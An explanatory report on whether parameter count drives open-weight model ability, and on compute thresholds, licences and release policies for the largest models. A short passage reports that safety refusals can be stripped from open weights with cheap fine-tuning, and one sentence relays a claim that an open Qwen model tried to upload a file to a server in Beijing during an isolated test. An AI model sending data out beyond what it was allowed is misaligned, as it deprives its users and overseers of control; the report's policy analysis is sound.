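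New closed models account for the rest of the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second, 5 points above its predecessor. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put K3.1 Pro's deficit at 11 to 12 points in December, a figure that must leave out Fable 5.2. Part of Fable 5.2's lead probably comes from long reasoning. The model generated 275 million tokens to complete the index, almost four times the median.

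### Gains without more parameters

Large differences in score between models of the same size would suggest that size is not the main source of ability. The Kimi K2 models all have about 1.04 trillion parameters, and the DeepSeek models in the next table all have 671 billion. The scores and compute estimates come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
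| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 140.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | no estimate | 151.6 |

DeepSeek's models gained 13 points in under a year and Moonshot AI's gained 11 in nine months, a rate of about 1.2 points a month for both. These gains took extra computing. Moonshot's K2.5 used nearly twice as much as K2, but DeepSeek needed only about a quarter more.

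Longer reasoning accounts for a good part of these gains. Kimi K2 answers directly, whereas K2 Thinking works through a problem in writing first. K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, more than any earlier model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025). Reasoning also made up for a roughly fourfold difference in parameters between two Alibaba models from the same summer. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 on the ECI, while the larger Qwen3-Max, which answered directly, scored 144.9.

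Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded, has also raised scores without making models larger. Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of this training between the preview and the release of the weights. Stanciuc reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of improvement without added parameters at the record size, because it is Kimi K3 with more training. Moonshot AI says it used substantially more compute for this stage and applied reinforcement learning to hundreds of kinds of task. 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a gain of 312 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which means winning about 86% of direct comparisons. K3 had gained 478 points over K2.6 on an earlier version of the test, with new data and a new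 architecture as well as 2.7 times as many parameters.

The gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 looks even larger but is less reliable. A Mistral chart lists Kimi K3 at 21%, while Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and Artificial Analysis measured 67%. The agent program, the time limit or the host may explain some of that difference. On Moonshot AI's test of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 56% to 61%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot AI's table and 59.6% in Alibaba's, so gaps of a few points between models from different tables mean very little.

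Alibaba's two largest models both have 2.4 trillion parameters. The newer Qwen4-Max costs an average of $1.67 per task on the company's internal work test, compared with $4.43 for Qwen3.8-Max, according to Stan in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Alibaba attributes the improvement to using fewer tokens, though lower prices per token could also contribute. Size doesn't predict Qwen4-Max's coding scores either. It scored slightly above Opus 5.5 on one coding test, but got 48.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost 19 points below the similarly large K3.1 Pro.

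### Models of different sizes

Comparing GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking is close to an experiment on the effect of total parameters. All three came out within seven weeks in late 2025 and reason before answering. They have similar active parameter counts and training compute, but the largest has three times as many total parameters as the smallest.

| Model | Total | Active | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Uncertainty range |
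|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 | 141.6 to 150.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 | 142.4 to 152.1 |

The scores differ by less than two points and don't rise steadily with size. This is consistent with the controlled experiments in which more experts saved training compute, because those savings would add perhaps a point or two here, too little to detect when the uncertainty ranges are about nine points wide. The comparison rules out a very large benefit from total size, at least on the benchmarks in the index.

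Smaller models have beaten larger ones released at nearly the same time. The 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4-Pro and the smaller Kimi K2.6 came out in the same week of April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported index scores of 52 for V4-Pro and 54 for K2.6. On a later version of the index, V4-Pro scored 44 and GLM-5.2, with about 750 billion parameters, scored 51. Mistral Large 4 has little more than a third of Kimi K3's parameters, yet its final version scored almost twice as high in Mistral's chart of Terminal-Bench 4.0 results. However, Large 4 was three months newer than K3, and K3.1 Pro later scored far above both.

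Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which is about a month older and roughly a quarter of its size, on nearly every test in Moonshot AI's table. K3 led by only about 2 points on GPQA Diamond and CritPt, but by 42 to 13 on SWE-Marathon and 63 to 41 on a test of questions about office documents. The biggest differences were mostly on long tasks with many steps. Extra parameters may help with these tasks, but developers also train models on them with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

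Very small models are harder to judge because the answer depends on the measure used. In February 2026, Alibaba released versions of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. They scored 144.9 and 146.1 on the ECI, a difference well within the margin of error. The smaller one activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, and it also scored higher than the original Kimi K2, a model 30 times its size that doesn't reason before answering.

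Small models score much lower on the newest Intelligence Index. On 2 December 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best open-weight model with fewer than 4 billion active parameters scored 11, compared with 46 for K3.1 Pro. The new index has harder tasks and more private questions, while small models often do well on familiar public tests. In September, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one GPU was 23 points behind the leader on the older index, and the best that fits on one server was 10 points behind.

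Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B is too new to have independent scores. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that it has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, plus a separate set of "n-gram embeddings". These tables of entries for short runs of tokens let a model store more information with very little extra arithmetic, so the 35 billion in the model's name understates how much it stores.

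A small model's score may also depend on a larger one. Developers often train small models to imitate a large model's answers, as Alibaba did with Qwen3. The small Qwen3 models have few parameters, but Alibaba had to train the large one first.

### Facts and parameters

Of a model's abilities, factual recall is the most directly related to size. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained small language models on invented biographies, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

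John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and found that they stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model can't necessarily hold that many bits of useful facts, since it also has to learn grammar and style from real text.

Experts that stay idle for most tokens still store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much information per parameter as a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 32 experts, although the MoE model used about 9% of its parameters for each token. If the same figures held for Kimi K3, it could store about 4.3 trillion bits, or 540 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B could store about 100 gigabytes, despite doing more arithmetic per token. In practice, both would store far less, because many facts appear only a few times in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rounding a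 finished model's parameters to 4 bits each cut its capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. K3's developers included the rounding in training, which should reduce the loss.

K3's scores fit this account. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, Kimi K2.6 answered 33% of the questions correctly and K3 answered 46%, according to Artificial Analysis. If size alone caused the gain, each doubling of the parameters would add about 9 percentage points. That is an upper estimate, because K3 also had better training data.

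Artificial Analysis also reports that K3's hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 26% to 28%. K3 declined to answer about 26% of questions, down from 41%.

Training can reduce false statements without making the model larger. According to 凤凰网, Moonshot AI's tests found that the share of false claims on questions designed to provoke errors fell from 23.4% with K3 to 8.3% with K3.1 Pro. A model can learn to identify gaps in its knowledge, which is a different skill from having more knowledge.

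Bojie Li estimates the size of closed models by asking them about obscure facts. Scores on these questions followed the total parameter count much more closely than the active count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Developers have found many ways to improve reasoning without adding parameters, but apparently no way to store many more obscure facts in a model of a given size.

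A model can look up some of what it doesn't store. With search and other tools, K3's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 43.5 to 56.0, above the 53.3 that Claude Fable 5 scored without tools. Fable 5 scored 63.0 with tools, so it still led when both models had them. A model presumably has to know enough about a subject to search for the right thing, as a person does.

### The densing law

The size needed for a given benchmark score has fallen quickly. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University measured this with a quantity they call capability density. They first trained a series of small reference models and fitted a curve that predicts a score from a model's size. For any other model, the curve gives an effective size, the number of parameters that a reference model would need for the same score:

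density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model with 3 billion parameters that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Xiao's team found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months, and called this trend the "densing law". At that rate, a model released a year later needs less than a tenth of the parameters for the same score.

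Epoch AI's ECI scores somewhat support a trend of this speed. Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, scored 113.1. Google's Gemma 2 9B, released eleven months later, scored 119.5 with less than a seventh of the parameters and about half the training compute. Google trained Gemma on four times as much text and had it imitate a larger model's predictions, so better training made up for its smaller size.

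The densing law describes progress on the public benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming that Xiao's team used. It probably overstates the progress of small models in general, because Li's results suggest that density for obscure facts has hardly changed, and small models score poorly on private tests. Density is also ambiguous for MoE models, because it depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. The small Qwen3.5 model, for example, matched Kimi K2 with a thirtieth of the total parameters and about an eleventh of the active ones.

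The law also allows a rough estimate of how much size contributes. Effective size is density times actual size, so doubling either one doubles effective size. Density doubles about 3.4 times a year and the record size about once, so growth in parameters accounts for slightly less than a quarter of the doublings in effective size. The estimate assumes that methods developed for small models work equally well in models hundreds of times larger, which nobody has tested directly.

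### Why size and scores rise together

A chart of open-weight models would show a strong correlation between size and score, because the largest models are also the newest. Suppose that ability depends on size N and on the date t, measured in years:

ability = α log₂N + βt + a constant

Here α is the gain from doubling a model's size, and β is the gain from a year's progress at a fixed size. The record size has doubled about once a year, so log₂N rises by about 1 each year. Plotting the ability of the record-size models against log₂N would therefore give a slope of α + β instead of α. The DeepSeek and Kimi K2 models improved by about 14 ECI points a year at a fixed size. At that rate, the plot would show a gain of about 14 points per doubling even if size had no effect.

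Kimi K2, for example, has 55% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 and scored 7.5 points higher six and a half months later. At 1.2 points a month, progress without any growth in size would have added nearly 8 points over the same period. Part of that monthly rate comes from reasoning, which K2 didn't yet have, so its extra parameters may still have helped. But DeepSeek gained at least as much by improving its existing model.

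Larger models tend to be newer, and companies that can afford to train one with a trillion parameters can usually also afford more text, experiments and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as BLOOM, but DeepSeek trained it on more than 80 times as much text. Chen, Chen and colleagues point out in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) that architecture, data, training methods and scale all vary together in released models, so comparing these models can't establish which factor caused a difference.

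The list of record sizes is also biased, because it includes only large models that were competitive. It leaves out those that performed badly, such as Snowflake's Arctic, so it contains no case in which size failed to help.

Comparing models from the same family avoids many of these problems because the developer, the release date and most of the training methods are the same or nearly the same. The table uses Epoch AI's scores.

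| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Size ratio | Gain in ECI | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 2023 | 13 billion | 70 billion | 5.4 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen, 2023 | 7 billion | 14 billion | 2.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Yi, 2023 | 6 billion | 34 billion | 5.7 | 13.3 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 2026 | 35 billion | 397 billion | 11.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

In the three dense families, each doubling in size added about 3 to 6 points, far less than the 14 points that a year of better training added. At one doubling a year, size would account for about a fifth to a third of the yearly gain, close to the estimate from the densing law. Both estimates are rough, and the one calculated here combines gains per doubling from 2023 with the pace of progress in 2025, when developers were adding reasoning to their models.

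Even those 3 to 6 points come partly from extra computation, because doubling a dense model's parameters also doubles its computation. The gain per doubling is probably smaller in an MoE model, except on questions that depend on recalling facts.

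## What growing size means for laws and release decisions

Most laws on advanced AI regulate models according to the compute used to train them, and parameter count plays a minor role at most. By the usual estimate, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 is below the European Union's compute threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model less than half its size, is well above it. None of these laws bars developers from publishing a model's weights because of its size. Developers decide this themselves, and in 2026 several attached new conditions to their largest models or kept them closed.

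### Parameter counts in the law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses parameter counts in two places. Recital 98, part of the explanatory text before the articles, treats a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough to be a "general-purpose AI model", whose developer has to document it. Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model carries "systemic risk", the risk of serious harm on a large scale. The number of parameters comes first on that list, which also includes training data, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users.

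A billion parameters is a low threshold when the largest open model has 2,800 times as many. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission chose training compute above 10²³ FLOP as its working test for a general-purpose model. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Alibaba trained the family on about 36 trillion tokens, so this model took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to pass the compute test despite having fewer than a billion parameters.

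In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by size, as models with "at least tens of billions of parameters". They also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping to design weapons, or be easy to modify for such tasks. The order didn't specify whether to count total or active parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion total parameters and 5 billion active ones, so whether it met the size threshold would have depended on which were counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had to settle the question.

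### Compute thresholds

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII, in which case the same duties apply.

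American thresholds are ten times higher. The 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, uses the same figure to define a "frontier model". It puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶.

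The table applies both thresholds to the main training runs of six open models, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | no | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
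| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ | borderline | no |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | probably | no |

Kimi K3 passes the EU threshold if Moonshot AI trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104.2 billion) ≈ 16.0 trillion

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion, so K3 is probably over the threshold. K3 would need 160 trillion training tokens to reach the American one.

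V4-Pro would cross the EU threshold at 34 trillion tokens, and it may have crossed it already. The Commission's guidelines also count later training and the compute used to generate synthetic data, which can add a lot to the total. Epoch AI estimates that later training nearly doubled total training compute between Kimi K2 and K2.5.

The guidelines also let developers estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chip's advertised speed and the share of that speed used. For Mistral Large 4, with 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs running for about two months at between a fifth and a third of their 16-bit speed, this gives roughly 1 to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral's trillion-parameter model could therefore exceed the threshold even though Moonshot AI's, which has fewer active parameters, does not.

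### What each test misses

A model's parameter count is easier to verify than its training compute, since outsiders have to guess how many tokens Kimi K3 was trained on. But the parameter count does not reflect training at all, so it is the same for Kimi K3 and the much stronger K3.1 Pro.

Training compute does count K3.1 Pro's additional training, but it treats every operation as equally useful, even though a sparse model can match a dense one trained with several times as much compute. A fixed compute threshold is therefore stricter for dense models, so it can cover Llama 3.1 405B but not Kimi K2, which is clearly stronger. Training methods also improve. If developers repeated each year the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot AI reports between K2 and K3, three years of progress would improve models below the threshold as much as an about 16-fold increase in compute.

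Both measures can be poor guides to the risk a law is meant to address, as cybersecurity shows. The Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis tests whether a model can find, reproduce and fix security flaws in code. In the results that Mistral published with Large 4's weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57% and Kimi K3 scored 41%. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists V4.1 Flash at 552 billion total and 16 billion active parameters, which makes it a fifth of K3's size. It would need more than 100 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Under both measures, K3 would be the greater concern, although it scored lower on the index. The index is only a rough guide to danger because fixing flaws is defensive work, but the ability to find and reproduce them is also useful to attackers.

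The EU uses a compute threshold backed by a longer list of criteria, which at least allows for such cases. Its weakness is that someone at the Commission has to notice the model and act. A fixed threshold applies automatically and lets developers know before training starts which rules will apply.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act normally gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties: write technical documentation for regulators, write documentation for companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act waives both documentation duties for models released under a free and open-source licence if the weights and information about the architecture and use are public. Developers of these models who are based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.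 The copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory, and none of these exemptions apply to models with systemic risk.

A model needs more than downloadable weights to qualify for the exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence requires one for large companies that host models, so K3 probably wouldn't qualify even if its compute were below the threshold. V4-Pro has the standard MIT licence, which has no such requirement, and would qualify unless its compute is above the threshold.

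Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the whole main training run of Kimi K2. Almost nobody who adapts K3 would reach the threshold. Because it rises with the size of the original run, others can use more compute to modify a larger model without taking on these duties.

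### Whether size keeps a model from being misused

Very few people own hardware that can run Kimi K3 as published, so most users reach it through a hosting company. Some people therefore think a model's size offers some protection. A government can't watch everyone with a laptop, but it could require a few dozen hosts to identify their customers, watch for attacks and refuse harmful requests. More than ten outside providers offer K3, and several run it on their own chips, according to *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* from Tencent's technology news site, 腾讯科技.

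The cost of running the model would not stop an organised group. At Hyperstack's rate of $64 an hour for 32 H100s, a week with a private copy of K3 costs about $10,750. The protection therefore depends on supervision by the hosting company, which would have to know what the customer was doing with the machines. A company that rents out bare servers usually doesn't. A government or a large criminal group could also buy its own servers or rent them in a country with no such rules.

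Safety training is a weak substitute for supervision. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests in its tests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures describe the models as published, and anyone who has the weights can retrain them. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with one GPU and less than $200. Retraining a model 40 times as large takes more chips, but a day on Hyperstack's 32 chips costs only about $1,500.

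Critics of open release mainly object that it is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once its weights are public. This also affects ordinary safety updates. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), Mistral observed after the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. A company that runs its own copy gets those changes only if it installs a new version, and an attacker would keep using the old one.

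Smaller copies weaken the barrier further. Within months of K3's release, volunteers had compressed it and removed enough experts to fit it on a single Mac Studio. Developers can also distil a large model by training a small one on its answers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled copies of frontier models if making them cost more than $5 million in compute, but most small distilled models cost far less.

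A smaller copy of a model probably loses more of its capability for some kinds of misuse than for others. Small models can come close to large ones at programming, but they store fewer obscure facts, as the previous section showed. Size may therefore hinder misuse that depends on rare technical knowledge, such as some work on chemical weapons, more than misuse that depends on coding skill. But a search tool can supply some of the missing facts, so size is only a partial barrier even to misuse that depends on rare knowledge.

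The memory of a leading NVIDIA chip grew from 80 gigabytes in 2022 to 288 in 2025, or about 1.5-fold a year, so any given model needs fewer chips each year. But the largest open-weight model has roughly doubled in size each year, so each new record holder needs more chips than the last. Size probably delays casual misuse of a new model by a year or so, but it is much less of an obstacle to a well-funded group, which can run the model on the day the weights are released.

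### Licences for the largest models

The licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name. K3's goes further, as Willison noted on the day of its release, and Moonshot AI no longer describes it as a modified MIT licence. Moonshot AI allows anyone to use, change and sell the model, with two main conditions:

- A company that offers "Model as a Service" needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months. The term covers giving outsiders access to a model with real control over its inputs, settings or training data.
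- A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K3".

Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to access through Moonshot AI's own products or certified partners. Model as a Service doesn't include products with K3 built into a specific feature or companies that only pass requests to another host.

The revenue limit counts a company's whole income, however little of it comes from K3. 虎嗅's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) gives the example of a start-up that doesn't need an agreement even though all of its $19 million in annual revenue comes from selling access to models. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs one before its first sale.

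The large American cloud companies will need a deal with Moonshot AI, but the blog Interconnected, which calls the limit "comically low", overstates the case when it expects almost every host to need one. 虎嗅 reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025.

Moonshot AI has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, according to Tencent Tech (腾讯科技). At the standard price of $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot would receive up to $4.50. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had yet to agree on how to audit the number of tokens sold. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements.

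Other developers have made different choices for their largest models.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | hosts with revenue above $20 million |
| Qwen3.8-Max | large hosts, above a revenue limit |
| MiniMax M3 | commercial users above a $20 million revenue limit |
| Mistral Large 4 | all commercial hosts |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | nobody (MIT licence) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | nobody (Apache 2.0 licence) |

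Alibaba's two rows show terms that vary with model size. It restricts the 2.4-trillion-parameter model and leaves the small one free, which attracts developers without giving rival hosts the flagship. DeepSeek kept V4-Pro free to host, but 虎嗅 reports that DeepSeek raised its own peak prices by 350%. Mistral's terms have no revenue threshold, so even a tiny host needs permission. KIberblick also finds the boundary unclear for products in which customers can write almost any prompt.

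These licences protect developers' income but do very little for safety. Kimi K3's licence has no list of forbidden uses and requires only that users obey laws and regulations, which an attacker would ignore. Such licences might still help safety indirectly, because Moonshot AI will know the largest hosts of its model and could ask them for safeguards as part of a deal.

### Mistral's preview and Alibaba's closed flagship

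Mistral let people test Large 4 before releasing the weights. Franzen reports that the company planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Anyone else could also use the preview through Mistral's service. Mistral could still change the model or cut off a user while the weights were on its own servers.

The preview was a weak test of whether to release the model at all. Mistral opened the preview and promised the weights by the end of the month on the same day, before outsiders had tried the model. Training continued during the preview, so the released model was noticeably better at programming than the one people had tested at the start. The refusal rate rose by about two percentage points over the same period. Mistral's announcement includes praise from security companies such as Booz Allen, but endorsements in a product launch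 are better evidence of usefulness than of risk.

Mistral argues for releasing the model on the grounds that defenders need it. A closed provider may refuse a company's legitimate request to test its own systems because the request looks like an attack, and the provider can change its rules at any time. A security team with its own copy avoids both problems. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to attackers with their own copies. Which side gains more probably depends on whether defenders can fix flaws found with such models as fast as attackers can exploit them.

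Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max when it launched the model on 16 November. It had released the weights of the equally large Qwen3.8-Max three months earlier, so size can't be the reason. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data that would improve attack skills, kept data for defensive work such as fixing software flaws, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These changes would have made an open release safer, so they don't explain the decision either.

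A commercial motive seems more likely. Qwen3.8-Max already had restrictions on large hosts, and keeping a model closed is a stronger version of the same policy. Alibaba also usually kept its Max models closed before 2026.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which described for the first time when the company would not release a model's weights. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. The policy contains no threshold for parameters or compute. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company rates each area separately, so a good overall benchmark score doesn't determine whether it releases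 the weights.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | at or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier | further analysis, stricter safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | at or above the frontier models | no release unless the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin |

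The conditions for L2 are the most detailed. 程 (2026) writes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek must favour safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. It must also test the model without the filters that protect its own website, because people who download the weights won't have them. The further analysis compares the remaining risk with "red lines" that DeepSeek bases on a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing.

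A relative standard makes sense because a model weaker than what anyone can already download gives an attacker little that is new. But it also means that another company's release can loosen DeepSeek's rules. If Moonshot AI published a model with stronger hacking skills, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could immediately drop from L2 to L1. Two developers could take turns releasing more capable models, with each release adding only a little risk. The policy partly allows for this, since DeepSeek says it will record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

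The tiers would treat size very differently than the EU's presumption does. If the Cyber Index were the test, Kimi K3, the largest open model, would have been L1 for cyberattacks in October because the much smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher. L3 would rarely apply, given how far open models trail the best closed ones, but a model could reach it in a single area.

Outsiders would find the policy hard to check. DeepSeek only has to document the safety margin for L3 internally, and *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams and invites outside experts when necessary. But DeepSeek promises to publish evaluation results and the reasons for each release. It also commissioned Concordia AI to assess the August version of V4-Pro, and the results came out on 25 November.

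It is unclear whether the policy is in force. 观察者网 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, a day after it was published. DeepSeek might be revising it or might have withdrawn it. In the saved copies, DeepSeek begins by committing to keep releasing weights, arguing that openness speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect a model and lets users keep control of their data.

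European law may also have influenced the document. Its four risk areas closely match those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which also calls for developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks.

### American restrictions on Chinese models

The US government has generally favoured open weights but has become more hostile to Chinese ones. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks. In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced export controls on closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted open ones. The Trump administration dropped those controls in May, and in July it published an AI plan that encouraged American companies to release open models.

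Existing restrictions concern who may use or supply a model. Brand and Lambert report that a Homeland Security order in October 2026 barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. The order doesn't make clear whether it also covers models that others have built with DeepSeek's help. NVIDIA, for example, has relied heavily on DeepSeek models in training its Nemotron series. A strict reading could exclude these American models because they learned from text produced by DeepSeek's.

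In June 2025, members of both parties in Congress proposed broader limits in the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Its sponsors argue that such systems are a security risk inside government. Senator Josh Hawley had gone further that January with a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics said it could make downloading DeepSeek's models a crime.

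Running a Chinese model on American servers removes the most obvious risk, that its developer sees users' data, but the model itself could still behave in unwanted ways. Stan mentions that the Canadian company Cohere claimed an open Qwen model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. This is one company's account of a rival's model, but it shows why using American servers may not be enough protection for sensitive work.

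The Chinese state newspaper Global Times argues against restriction. Its article *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) presents interest from Microsoft, Amazon and Google as proof that political pressure conflicts with market demand. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the talks do suggest that American companies see demand for K3. Brand and Lambert instead conclude from the procurement order that the United States needs its own open models. They note that the start-up Reflection had just released one with 501 billion parameters.

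In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should judge the added risk of an open model by how much it helps an attacker beyond search engines, closed models and other existing tools. They found too little evidence to judge this for most kinds of misuse. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to open, and that developers could get many of the same benefits through gradual release and controlled access. The models of 2024 gave good support to Kapoor and Bommasani's position. The support is weaker for models that can find and reproduce security flaws, and DeepSeek's L2 and L3 conditions are close to Seger's position.

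A model's size affects how well an American ban on Chinese models could work. The United States can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it could forbid American cloud companies from hosting them. For Kimi K3, that would cut off most American users, because few could run the model themselves. It would have far less effect on the small Qwen models that make up most downloads of Chinese models and run on a single GPU.

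### China's draft export rule

China's government has a policy of supporting open models, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for a stronger open-source ecosystem. But in October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed that developers get government approval before sharing frontier AI models and some other technologies abroad. Brand and Lambert say the draft would automatically approve open-source technology, and they consider the alarm about the proposal overblown. Some observers they trust think its main aim is to prevent sales of Chinese start-ups to foreign buyers, such as Meta's attempted purchase of the agent company Manus.

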